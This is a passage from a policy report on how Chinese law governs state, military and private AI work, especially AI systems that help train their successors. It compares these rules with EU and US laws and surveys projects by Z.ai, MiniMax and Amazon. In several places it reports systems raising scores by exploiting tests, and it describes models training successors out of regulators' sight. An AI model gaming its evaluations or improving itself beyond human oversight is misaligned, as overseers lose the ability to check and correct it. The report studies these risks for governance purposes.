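The supervisors' limited independence is a weakness. When a project is on the list for expert review, a university directly under a central body applies to the responsible ministry. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) explain in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* that the industry ministry oversees the Seven Sons of National Defence, a group of public universities that work closely with the armed forces. These universities would presumably apply to that ministry. It also promotes the AI industry and co-issued the ethics measures.

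The Chinese Academy of Sciences was also among the bodies that issued the AI Ethics Measures, and its institutes won 92 AI-related military contracts in 2023 and 2024, more than any other research institution in McFaul and colleagues' data. A ministry that wants a university's military research to succeed is not a very independent judge of whether to stop it, though this does not show that any ethics review was lax.

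### Government departments that use AI

In October 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the state planning agency issued guidelines for government departments on using large models in their work. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) list 13 typical uses, including answering citizens' questions, drafting documents, analysing drone footage, predicting market risks and warning of natural disasters.

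For general tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents, the guidelines call for departments to adopt only market-tested models that have completed filing with the cyberspace regulator. The Generative AI Measures alone would not require a filing for drafting documents, because that is internal work. The guidelines partly fill this gap by limiting what departments buy, so a company should not be able to sell a government office an unfiled model for ordinary tasks, even if the public will never use it.

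For specialised tasks such as law enforcement or market supervision, a department may train a model using its own data and experts. Under the guidelines, national ministries are encouraged to explore joint training of specialised models, but counties should in principle use the models and computing power of the government above them. This limits the number of public offices likely to train models and keeps most government training to narrow tasks, far from a general-purpose model that could do AI research.

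Under the guidelines, departments should nevertheless keep improving their models through routine updates, additional training data and feedback from officials and other users. Each version could therefore supply some of the material for the next. But the guidelines give AI a "supportive" role, and the updates they describe are ordinary software maintenance by staff. They also encourage departments to explore AI agents, but don't mention agents taking over this maintenance.

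The guidelines require departments that provide large model services to comply with the Generative AI Measures, including algorithm filing and security assessment. This supports the reading that Article 2 does not exempt a ministry's public chatbot. It is less clear whether a province must file a model that it offers only to its own cities and counties. The guidelines do not limit the requirement to services for the public, but a guidance document cannot widen the scope of a departmental rule, so a model only for officials is probably still outside the Measures.

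Other requests in the guidelines apply to government models generally, including internal ones. Departments should test a model's algorithms, outputs, functions and vulnerabilities before launch. They should also record the source, type and amount of training data, and keep and regularly audit logs of how the model runs. This is more than the Generative AI Measures require of a company that uses a model internally. However, the CAC and the planning agency describe the guidelines as a "basic reference" and set no penalties.

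A department that neglects its network security also faces milder consequences under the Cybersecurity Law than a company would. The law sets fines of up to 10 million yuan for the most damaging security failures. But under Article 72, when the operator of a state agency's network fails in its duties, a higher-level or other relevant agency orders it to correct the problem, and the officials responsible face discipline. Discipline can seriously affect an official's career, but it happens inside the government, which need not tell the public much about what went wrong.

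Classified systems follow the requirements of the national secrecy authorities. If Beijing kept a very powerful model inside government, as Hogue-Spears suggests it might, some of the rules for that model could also be secret.

### How the armed forces make their own rules

The Generative AI Measures do not mention the armed forces, but a military laboratory is outside them because it does not serve the public. The armed forces also have their own rules. Article 117 of the Legislation Law lets the Central Military Commission make military regulations. Theatre commands, the services and arms of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the Armed Police can make lower-ranking military rules, and both kinds apply within the armed forces. According to NPC Observer, the law's 2023 revision updated the list of bodies that can make these rules to match the military's reorganisation after 2016.

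Article 117 lacks several checks that apply to civilian rulemaking. A ministry must report its rules to the State Council within 30 days, and the State Council can change or annul them. The articles that set out these powers do not include military regulations. The State Council must also publish its own regulations promptly, but Article 117 does not require military regulations to be published.

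The legislature formally ranks above the Commission, because military regulations must accord with the Constitution and statutes. The legislature could therefore write an AI statute that binds military laboratories. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. It is unclear from his reported remarks whether a statute would cover military research.

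The legislature would be very unlikely to impose a legal limit on military AI against the leadership's wishes. Article 21 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) puts the armed forces under the Communist Party's leadership, and Xi Jinping heads both the Party and the Central Military Commission. In practice, such a limit would need his support, whichever body issued it.

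Article 79 of the Cybersecurity Law also leaves the protection of military networks to separate rules made by the Commission. Older commentaries cite this provision as Article 78, its number before the 2025 amendment. Article 54 of the Data Security Law similarly leaves the protection of military data to the Commission, but requires its measures to follow that law.

Both clauses concern the security of networks and data. They do not mention research, testing or training, and neither is a general exemption for military AI. The Cybersecurity Law's list of definitions also leaves out "military network". The term clearly covers a computing centre on a military base, but it is less clear whether it covers a commercial data centre that runs one military project alongside work for ordinary customers.

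Article 2 of the AI Ethics Measures covers risky AI research in China in general terms, so read literally, it might include military laboratories. But government departments and scientific bodies issued the Measures, and a civilian ministry has no obvious power to enforce them inside the armed forces. More plausibly, the Commission decides what kind of ethics review, if any, its own researchers need.

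### Contractors between the two systems

Many of the people who build AI for the armed forces work for state-owned companies, universities or private firms. Signing a military contract does not make these organizations part of the armed forces. Military regulations apply within the armed forces, so they do not directly bind a private software company, although a contract can require the company to follow them.

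Contractors also have obligations under defence legislation. The Chinese text of Article 2 of the National Defence Law extends the law to science, technology and education related to military activities, and a separate chapter covers defence research, production and procurement. Under Article 77 of the Legislation Law, the Premier and the chairman of the Central Military Commission can jointly sign regulations on national defence development. Such a regulation would be a natural way to cover both a military laboratory and the company that supplies its models.

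Suppose a private company uses model A to train model B for the armed forces, on its own computers. The Generative AI Measures do not apply, because B does not serve the public. The company's ethics committee should in principle review the project if it poses one of the risks in the AI Ethics Measures, but some members might not be allowed to know what B is for. If the company later puts B into a public chatbot, the CAC can ask about B's training data. The company may then have to work out what it can disclose without revealing military secrets, and the published rules do not clearly settle who would decide that.

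| Organisation | Generative AI Measures | Ethics review of AI research | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian state laboratory or university | Only if it serves the public | Yes, for risky projects | Cybersecurity Law, plus secrecy rules for state secrets |
| Government department | Only if it serves the public | Yes, if it conducts risky research | Cybersecurity Law, enforced through orders and discipline |
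| Armed forces | No, for internal work | Probably left to the Central Military Commission | Rules of the Central Military Commission |
| Civilian contractor | Only if it serves the public | Yes in principle, though secrecy may limit it | Usually the Cybersecurity Law; unclear on networks shared with the military |

### What secrecy hides

China does not necessarily publish even its rules for making military rules. According to Xinhua, the revised regulations on military legislation have 85 articles in 13 chapters and took effect in March 2024. When the South China Morning Post reported Xi's order in January 2024, the authorities had not released the full text.

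The Commission could likewise have unpublished rules on how military units test AI, or on how much freedom an AI system may have in research. Such rules might be stricter than the civilian ones, since commanders have good reason to want systems that obey them. Or they might cover only weapons, and not a model that trains another model in a laboratory. The absence of published rules is not good evidence for either possibility.

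Some contracts show that military buyers are interested in reliability. McFaul and colleagues found that Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract for a module to analyse uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and for an environment to verify the results. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won another for research on controlling a neural network's decision-making module. However, these purchases do not show that a military laboratory must pass any test before it uses an AI system. The contract titles also do not refer to AI systems that train their successors.

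### How military-civil fusion works in practice

Military-civil fusion grew out of earlier attempts to connect China's defence industry with the rest of the economy. Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms companies to make civilian goods from 1978. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi made it central to his defence programme. It is mainly meant to give the armed forces better access to civilian technology and increase competition among their suppliers. McFaul and colleagues note that Beijing now uses the term less often in public, although its goals have not changed.

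Much of this happens through ordinary procurement. The PLA publishes a request, companies and universities bid, and the winner supplies a product or research. Suppliers can gain subsidies, a better reputation, and access to later invitation-only contracts. Profit margins can also be higher than in the civilian market.

Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, is an example of the results Beijing wants. A former deputy director of a state-owned aircraft design institute founded the company in 2016, and the governments of Fujian and Guangxi later invested heavily in it. Tengden then sold a combat drone, the TB-001, to the PLA Rocket Force. The sale was one of the first known cases of a supplier outside the state-owned defence industry providing the PLA with a complete military system.

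McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024 to measure how common such suppliers are. They counted language models, drones, simulation software, data systems and many other products as AI-related. They found that 1,560 organisations won at least one contract, and they looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more.

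| Type of supplier | Number in the group of 338 | Average contract value |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $161,438 |
| Firms that do not report state ownership | 243 | $170,048 |

The firms that did not report state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two-thirds of these firms had started after 2010. But the state-owned companies won much larger contracts, worth $242.9 million in total, compared with $100.8 million for the firms that did not report state ownership. Eleven of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with close ties to defence.

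Civilian universities also took part. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University won seven, one of them for a prototype that models the behaviour of several cooperating AI agents. East China Normal University won five, although the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that rates Chinese universities' military links, had classified it as low risk. A university's official status therefore does not reliably indicate whether any of its work is military.

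### How far the fusion goes

The same figures can support a more sceptical view, that Beijing has only partly achieved its ambition of fusion. The established state companies still received most of the money. Private firms continue to face high barriers, especially in major weapons programmes, and past attempts to increase competition had mixed success. Counting only contracts with published values, private firms won about $415,000 each over two years, which would be a small part of most technology companies' business.

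McFaul and colleagues think Beijing's efforts to widen procurement may be yielding results, but their study could not determine whether the fusion policy was responsible for the new suppliers. These suppliers appeared while China's technology sector was growing rapidly, and many drone and software companies might have looked for military customers anyway, as such companies do in other countries.

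The category of firms without reported state ownership depends on what companies publish about themselves. Some of these firms almost certainly have informal or hidden links to the state, which would make the rise of independent private suppliers look greater than it is. iFlytek Digital, the most successful of them with 20 contracts, was a subsidiary of the speech technology company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among its owners afterwards. The data also exclude classified contracts, where cooperation between civilian companies and the armed forces might be deeper.

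The armed forces regularly buy AI from a wide range of civilian organisations. But the contracts do not show that every Chinese AI company works for the military, or that the armed forces can see and use whatever a private laboratory develops. For successor training, a particular company's military contracts matter more than the general policy.

### Whether the military trains frontier models

Requests for products show more about what the armed forces want than contract awards do. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) analysed more than 9,000 public AI-related requests that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024, concentrating on systems for command, communications, intelligence, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting. The PLA wanted software that could combine data from many sensors, predict political events, detect ships and submarines, coordinate drones,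 and create and identify deepfakes.

Many of these requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and Probasco and colleagues interpret them largely as trials and prototypes. In that time, a company could plausibly connect an existing language model to a military database or train a narrow model to recognise ships. Building a frontier model from scratch would usually take much longer, because the developer has to collect data and run many experiments before the main training run.

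Some requests were for suppliers to deploy civilian language models, including DeepSeek's. Another was for a system combining general foundation models with specialised ones that process video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources. Here the armed forces would be building a system around existing models. The supplier might train some of them further on military data, but that would be adaptation, which means adjusting a finished model for a particular use.

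Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes the same pattern. Private companies won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek-based tools for the PLA, possibly because they could respond to the new models faster than state-owned companies. Researchers at military institutions often wrote about further uses, and some pilot projects had already begun. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises a wider analysis by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul of three years of procurement requests. It too describes tests of AI for military tasks such as steering unmanned vehicles, tracking ships and finding targets.

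The contract values also suggest adaptation. About 2,090 of the contracts in McFaul and colleagues' data had published values, totalling $535.5 million, or an average of roughly $256,000. DeepSeek's 2026 funding round raised about 30 times that total. Even the more expensive contracts described in the study were for applied systems, such as a $5.1 million contract for collecting and using large amounts of data. A frontier programme would probably require much larger purchases of computing power over several years.

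A shortage of suitable chips would make a secret programme harder still. Graylin reported that civilian laboratories get around the shortage largely by using foreign chips in data centres abroad, but a military laboratory could hardly train a secret model there. Some of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read were for chips designed by Nvidia and AMD, so the armed forces apparently want more of these chips. The requests do not show how many the armed forces already have, or whether they use them to train large models.

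None of this rules out frontier training by a military body. The most sensitive projects are the least likely to appear in a public request. A military institute with its own researchers and computers might not need an outside supplier, and so would leave few traces in procurement records. Both detailed studies end in December 2024, before AI systems were as useful for AI research as they are now. Probasco and colleagues add that a request does not show whether anybody delivered a working system or the armed forces adopted it.

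Public evidence suggests that the armed forces are mainly customers for civilian models. This weakens the strongest version of the state-programme view, which holds that limits on private companies would miss the most dangerous training because it happens in military laboratories. If the PLA depends on DeepSeek and other civilian developers for its best language models, a rule restraining those developers would also affect what the PLA could use later.

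This dependence has limits, because a military unit can download any model with public weights and train it further without a contract and without telling the developer. The unit could then give the model access to computers and ask it to design a successor, and civilian regulators might not know. Since most of the expensive work would already be done, such a project would need far less money than building the original model. The small budgets in the public records are therefore weaker evidence against it than against a full frontier programme.

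A Chinese state body is still more likely to attempt autonomous successor training in a large civilian laboratory than in a military unit. Such a laboratory can recruit openly, publish its results and cooperate with companies that have the necessary computing power. Unlike a military unit, it is also clearly subject to the AI Ethics Measures.

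## Chinese work on self-improving AI and where it falls under the rules

Chinese laboratories already use AI systems to help build new models, so the research exclusion covers existing projects. At least one company says it wants to automate the whole training process, but no Chinese laboratory has publicly shown an AI system training its successor without human direction. In the published cases, people still set the goals and make the main decisions.

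### Five levels of self-improvement

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a road map by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions, classifies AI systems by how much control they have over their own improvement. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the researchers uploaded it on 10 September 2026, before peer review.

In CNA's summary, an AI system at the first of the five levels carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. It then begins to choose how to upgrade itself. At later levels it works out what new information or experience it needs and keeps adapting after its release. At the fifth level it continually refines the methods for improving AI.

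At the first level, a laboratory's model A might run a list of experiments that an engineer wrote. At the fifth, A would rewrite the procedure for choosing and judging experiments, and its successor, B, would use the new procedure to build C.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found that researchers use "self-improvement" for anything from a model revising one answer to a system that conducts AI research. Under the road map's stricter standard, an improvement counts as recursive self-improvement only if it lasts beyond a single task and successor systems inherit it.

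*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the road map also distinguishes between structural and effective recursion. Recursion is structural when a change that one version made controls a later round of improvement. It is effective when an independent assessment finds that this produces better successors on a comparable budget. If version A rewrites the improvement procedure and version B uses it to produce version C, but C is no better than B, the recursion is only structural. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), the road map leaves open whether gains reliably build up over several generations.

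The fifth level requires more than training a successor without human direction. If Model A chose the data, ran the training and approved its successor, B, it would still not reach level five if it never improved the method it followed.

The researchers call for strict safeguards, including verified testing environments to establish whether an update is safe and beneficial before anyone deploys it. How much this helps depends on whether "deploying" includes internal use, and on who builds and verifies the tests, since A might both build and verify them.

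They also acknowledge obstacles. Software engineering offers a fairly clear path through the levels, while robotics and scientific discovery are harder. Repeated rounds could need human supervision and enormous computing power, and would be pointless if they cost more than the improvements were worth. A system might also raise its scores by exploiting weaknesses in the tests.

The researchers give no timetable. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that their paper is not a practical road map to self-improving AI, though it could help policymakers understand the risks. She added that because the paper describes a gradual handover, there may never be an obvious last model built by people.

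### Z.ai's plan for full self-training

Z.ai, a Beijing company listed in Hong Kong, has announced the most ambitious plan, for a "fully self-training system". On 13 September 2026 it said it had raised about $5 billion, $2 billion from new shares and $3 billion from bonds that investors can convert into shares. About 60 per cent of the net proceeds will go to this system and the company's next-generation models, according to Reuters' *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion through share, convertible bond sales*.

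That is roughly $3 billion, but the self-training system will receive only part of it. Global Times' *Z.AI raises $5 billion via share sale, bond issuance* reports that the same 60 per cent also has to pay for the computing infrastructure that trains models and runs them for customers.

*智谱宣布完成约 50 亿美元融资，用于下一代 GLM 基础模型研发* (杨, 2026) reports that Z.ai's stock exchange filing describes full self-training as the next model in its GLM family training in environments that the previous one built. The planned work includes automatically generating and filtering training data, building tasks for models to practise on, and adapting software to Chinese chips.

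About two weeks earlier, Z.ai's managers had given a broader definition, according to *智谱要用50亿美元织一张网* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. They said the next flagship model would train and improve itself at every stage, from pre-training, where a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data, to post-training, where it develops particular skills and behaviour. They thought the hardest problem was whether a model could judge itself, decide when to stop training and correct its own mistakes.

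Engineers could still design the experiments and approve the results if A only built practice tasks for B, as the filing describes. The managers described A as also deciding when B was finished, which would remove one of the main points where a person could stop the process.

Z.ai currently uses more modest methods. It has a model generate data by playing against itself, has other models check the data, and trains on the data that passes. An agent based on its GLM-5.3 model also corrects the software that runs models on Chinese chips. 凤凰网 reports that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek are also exploring automated training, but that no company claims to have achieved full self-training. According to the commentary, frequent human intervention will probably remain necessary in the short term.

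### MiniMax's account of its M2.7 model

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has described in detail how its model M2.7 helped with its own development. The company launched M2.7 on 18 March 2026, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026). MiniMax reports that before the launch, it had an internal version of M2.7 build a research harness, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions.

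MiniMax says its reinforcement learning team uses the harness to run experiments. A researcher discusses an idea with the agent, which reviews earlier work, prepares the data and launches the experiment. The agent then monitors progress, reads logs and fixes code, and researchers step in for critical decisions. MiniMax estimates that M2.7 can handle 30 to 50 per cent of this workflow. The estimate covers only this team's work, not the development of the whole model, and MiniMax does not explain how it arrived at the figure.

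In another experiment, M2.7 worked alone for more than 100 rounds to improve a model's programming performance. Each round, it analysed failures, changed the software around the model, ran an evaluation, and kept or reversed the change. Scores on MiniMax's internal tests rose by 30 per cent. The improvements came from better settings for how the model picks words, more specific instructions, and a way to detect when the agent was stuck in a loop.

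None of the changes MiniMax lists altered the model's weights. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that developers of software agents now use "recursive self-improvement" for loops like this, in which the model stays frozen and only something outside it improves. By that definition, M2.7 improved itself, though it did not train a successor.

MiniMax also entered M2.7 in 22 machine-learning competitions from a public benchmark, each small enough to run on a single graphics chip. Over three 24-hour trials, the model won medals in an average of 66.6 per cent of the competitions, behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 75.7 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 71.2 per cent. Outsiders can check these results more easily than the internal ones, but the competitions are much smaller than a frontier training run.

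MiniMax expects AI systems to gradually come to handle data preparation, training and evaluation without human involvement. In its account of M2.7, researchers still guide the work.

### The Amazon experiment

The clearest measurement of an AI system running post-training by itself comes from outside China. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers had their system train a 30-billion-parameter model, made by the American company NVIDIA, for a public logic-puzzle competition. Live Science discusses the experiment in its article on the Chinese road map.

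People first built and checked a workspace containing the base model, the training data and the code for training and evaluation. The system then ran four rounds without human intervention. In each round, eight AI agents each received a copy of the workspace. One repeated the baseline to measure random variation, and the other seven tried different changes to the data or the training method. Another agent summarised the results, and a "meta agent" decided what the next round should explore. The meta agent could not edit its own basic rules, and every round started from the original workspace.

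| Round | Internal test score | Public leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth of roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026. In the third round, the agents raised the internal score sharply while the leaderboard score barely moved. The meta agent then began looking for changes that would improve the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one. It could do this because the leaderboard gave it an outside measure to compare with its own. A laboratory that let A write and mark all of B's tests would have no outside measure.

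Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their result comes from one unrepeated campaign on one base model and one benchmark. The system also checked the leaderboard between rounds and tried to raise its score there, so the final score does not come from a completely fresh test. They ran the same system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but because they had no human results for comparison, those runs show only that the process could finish at those sizes.

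The agents trained many versions of a puzzle-solver without human help, but no puzzle-solver took over as the researcher. The experiment was therefore not recursive self-improvement in the sense of one model training the next and then handing over to it.

### The sceptics' objections

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI generating better and better AIs by itself is "nonsense". He pointed out that computer systems have refined themselves through feedback for decades. He argued that to improve recursively, a system would also have to upgrade its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

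This is a good argument against expecting a runaway process soon. It is weaker against worries about a single round of successor training, because a company can supply the chips for model A to train model B, so A would not have to design any hardware.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that developers have used older models to help create newer ones for years, and that attempts to have models train and improve other systems have brought minor gains, without big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, thinks companies are now much closer to such leaps. He cites data from Anthropic, whose Claude model leads 26 per cent of the company's model research and development under human supervision. MiniMax's estimate of 30 to 50 per cent measures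 something different from Anthropic's figure and covers a single workflow.

There is also some evidence about which parts of the work remain hard to automate. According to the newsletter Turing Post, researchers from Tsinghua University and other institutions studied AI agents that post-train other models, and distinguished between carrying out an existing training plan and rethinking it. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, nine of the model's developers rated AI's autonomy in their own work on a five-level scale. They rated it at level four for experiments and deployment, meaning that AI works independently within goals and limits that people set, and at level two for designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms.

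Those ratings are opinions, and the boundary may be moving. The meta agent in Amazon's experiment rethought one part of its plan when it stopped relying on the internal score. But it did so under rules that people had written, including one that made the leaderboard the final measure.

### How much computing limits matter

Chinese laboratories have less computing power than their American competitors. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told CNA that American companies still appeared several months ahead and had more computing power for deployment. He called Chinese researchers very capable at getting performance from scarce hardware, but said the constraints "do still bite". This is his judgement, and he gave no figures for the gap in computing power.

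AI agents need chips to run, whether they answer customers or conduct research, so computing power for deployment also affects the training of successor systems. A laboratory with too few chips has to divide them among its customers, its research agents and the training runs that those agents start. Automating research may therefore make the shortage worse at first, because it replaces some of the researchers' time with computing. In the long run, however, self-improving systems could reduce both labour and computing costs, according to the road map.

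The shortage would be most serious for large experiments. Shi and colleagues estimate very roughly that one trial on their 30-billion-parameter model took a thousand times the resources of a trial on the small models used in most public demonstrations. Agents can repeat a small experiment until the result is clear, but each repetition at the larger size requires another full training run.

Money seems to be less of an obstacle. Z.ai raised about $4 billion in July 2026, two months before its latest fundraising. Global Times reports that Moonshot, a competitor of Z.ai, raised $3.5 billion in a round that had closed by late July. But American chip restrictions limit what these companies can buy with the money. Z.ai's plan to spend some of it on adapting software to Chinese chips suggests that the company does not expect easy access to foreign ones.

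These limits probably slow Chinese work on successor training more than they prevent it. MiniMax ran its competition tests on very little hardware, and a 30-billion-parameter model is small compared with the largest model Amazon's system trained. A Chinese laboratory could plausibly repeat the main Amazon experiment, but running hundreds of such trials on a frontier model would be much harder.

### Where each project falls under the rules

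Which rules apply to a project in China depends mainly on who runs it and whether it offers a service to the public, and hardly at all on how much of the work an AI system does.

| Project | Who runs it | Does it serve the public? | Duties in China now | Duties on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research described in the road map | Companies, universities and a state-backed laboratory | No | Ethics review of any risky experiment | The usual service duties if a laboratory offers the resulting system to the mainland public |
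| Z.ai's self-training system | A company | Not while it is internal | Probably an ordinary ethics review; data laws | Security assessment, algorithm filing, and duties on data and content |
| MiniMax's M2.7 | A company | Yes, since March 2026 | Service duties if the mainland public can use it; ethics review of risky internal research | Already released |
| A-Evolve-Training | Amazon researchers | No | None, unless part of the work took place in China | Service duties only if Amazon offered the model to the mainland public |

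Z.ai's next GLM will presumably be a general-purpose model, so its development probably falls under the ethics measures' entry on models that can shape public opinion. That would normally require an expert review, though Z.ai might be able to skip it by relying on the filing the model will need on release.

The public learned of Z.ai's plan from its Hong Kong stock exchange filing, where the company told investors how it would spend their money. None of the three CAC rules would have required Z.ai to disclose a private training project.

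Which rules apply can depend on timing, as M2.7 shows. The internal version helped with research before the launch on 18 March 2026, while the research exclusion still applied to it. The AI Ethics Measures took effect on 20 March, so only the general ethics measures of 2023 could have applied to that work. Even under the newer rules, a committee might have seen M2.7 as an ordinary research tool, since researchers chose the experiments and made the critical decisions.

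At launch, MiniMax offered M2.7 through its own agent product and an API. Either could make the company a provider under the Generative AI Measures if the mainland public had access. The required filing does not cover an AI system's role in training, so MiniMax described M2.7's role voluntarily. MiniMax can keep using M2.7 internally to develop its next model, and the exclusion would probably cover that work even though the company also offers M2.7 publicly.

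If a Chinese laboratory repeated the Amazon experiment in Beijing today, the Generative AI Measures would not apply, because entering a score on a leaderboard does not provide a service to the public. The laboratory would need an ethics review only if the project might pose one of the listed risks. It could reasonably argue that a model for logic puzzles poses none of them, which could leave the most autonomous of the four projects with the fewest duties.

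### What publishing the weights changes

Many Chinese laboratories publish the weights of their models, as MiniMax has done with M2.7. A laboratory that wants outside developers to adopt its model has a reason to publish it soon, so this practice can shorten the time a model spends in internal use. Open weights also let independent researchers test a published model without the company's permission, including on its ability to do AI research. That ability is relevant to TC260's warning in September that recursive self-improvement is already a visible tendency.

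But the laboratory publishes the weights after training, and the model may have started work by then, as the internal version of M2.7 had. Faster publication does not help much if the laboratory produces successors even faster. Suppose a laboratory publishes each model three months after finishing it, and each model needs one month to train the next. When outsiders start testing a model, the laboratory already has the next three.

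A laboratory can also publish one model and keep a stronger one for its own research. The Generative AI Measures do not require it to publish its best model or to disclose that it has a better one.

Even the right model weights contain no record of who selected the data, designed the experiments or decided that the model was ready. To find out how much of this A did, an investigator would need the laboratory's logs and the harness that A worked in.

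Publication also cannot be undone. If outside testers find that B is dangerous, the company can take down its own copy but cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

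## What a rule on autonomous successor training would need in China

A rule on autonomous successor training would have to apply while a model is still private, because that is when one model can train the next unobserved. It would also need a clear triggering event and a way for the regulator to find out when that event happens. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States face the same difficulties. Their main AI laws cover more of companies' internal use than the Generative AI Measures do, but they do not forbid an AI system from training its successor.

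### How European and American laws treat internal use

The European Union's AI Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before anyone puts a system on the market or into service. Article 2(6) excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(3) also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them.

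This looks much like Chinese law, but the Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use". In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper argue that once a company starts using an AI system internally, it has put the system into service and can no longer rely on the exclusion for development. They also doubt that the scientific exclusion covers AI that speeds up a company's commercial model development. They read that exclusion as covering systems built for science, such as models that safety researchers create to study bad behaviour.

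On this reading, a laboratory's model A would fall under the Act when it began work on model B. General-purpose models are more complicated, because the Act's scope clause mentions them only in connection with the market. But under Recital 97, such a model counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model that runs experiments needs software tools and access to computers, so Kwon and Casper expect most models in operational internal use to qualify. Their reading is untested and draws heavily on an analysis by Matteo Pistillo, one of Stix's co-authors on *AI Behind Closed Doors*.

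Even if they are right, European regulators would learn little about B. The Act's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, asks them to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life. They must also report serious incidents, including those involving unreleased models. But they have to submit a detailed report on a model's abilities only when they place it on the market. For an internal model, the regulator mostly gets a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

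California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, explicitly cover internal use. Large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must review these assessments when they decide to deploy a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". Every three months, they must send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of internal use.

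Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could let A run hundreds of experiments and still describe this as testing. The states receive summaries instead of the underlying test results and cannot independently check the summaries. New York also requires large developers to register before they develop a frontier model there, so officials at least know whom to ask. California has no register, but it protects employees who report dangers.

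*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. A Senate bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy request developers' code, training data and weights. But its ban on deployment without compliance would apply only once a system left the developer's custody. A company that kept a powerful model to itself could break the bill's other rules for years without triggering the ban, and the department might never know to request anything.

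Kwon and Casper group these problems into three gaps. It is unclear when internal use falls within a law's scope, companies assess their models at fixed points although the models keep changing, and regulators depend on companies to tell them what exists. To illustrate the second gap, they describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March its abilities may be very different, but the company has nothing to disclose if it judged each change too small to matter. Successor training would make this gap worse, because by March the company might be using another model altogether.

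### Where China's exclusion is ordinary and where it differs

AI laws commonly leave early research unregulated. The EU also excludes military systems, more explicitly than the Generative AI Measures, which never mention the armed forces. Under both the Measures and the American Senate bill, the state's ability to enforce its rules depends on a system being released.

China's exclusion is unusual because it covers enterprises' "use" of generative AI as well as research and development. Under Kwon and Casper's reading of European law, a company loses the exclusion for development once it starts using a model, whereas a Chinese company keeps its exclusion until it offers a service to the public, however much it uses the model internally. The Chinese wording is therefore clearer than the European wording, but it also exempts more activity.

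| Where the laboratory is | Does the law apply while A privately trains B? | What the authorities receive |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Probably, if A is in service for the company's own use | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents |
| California or New York | Yes, for a large developer, though some duties depend on "extensive" use | Quarterly risk summaries and incident reports |
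| China | The Generative AI Measures do not, but an ethics review may be necessary | Nothing under the Measures; a project registration if the ethics rules require expert review |

Chinese law is stricter in one respect, because an ethics committee can refuse to let a risky project begin. The California and New York laws rely mainly on disclosure, but they require large developers to report on internal use whether or not the developers consider a particular project risky. In China, the laboratory first judges whether the project is risky.

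### The possible routes

Chinese authorities could deal with successor training in at least five ways, some of which they could combine.

| Route | Who could adopt it | What could trigger it | What the regulator would see | Would it bind state and military bodies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the research exclusion | The CAC and the agencies that issued the Measures with it | An AI system starting to train another model internally | A filing on the project | Civilian state laboratories, but not the armed forces |
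| Add successor training to the ethics review list | The industry and science ministries | An application to start a project | A registered project, an expert opinion and progress reports | Civilian state laboratories; probably not the armed forces |
| Write a mandatory standard | The Standardisation Administration, probably using a TC260 draft | An AI agent gaining permission to start training runs | Technical records, if the standard or an inspector demands them | Civilian bodies within its scope; probably not the armed forces |
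| Set a threshold for computing power or capability | Whichever body issues the rule containing it | A project or model crossing the threshold | Computing records or test results | Depends on the rank of the rule |
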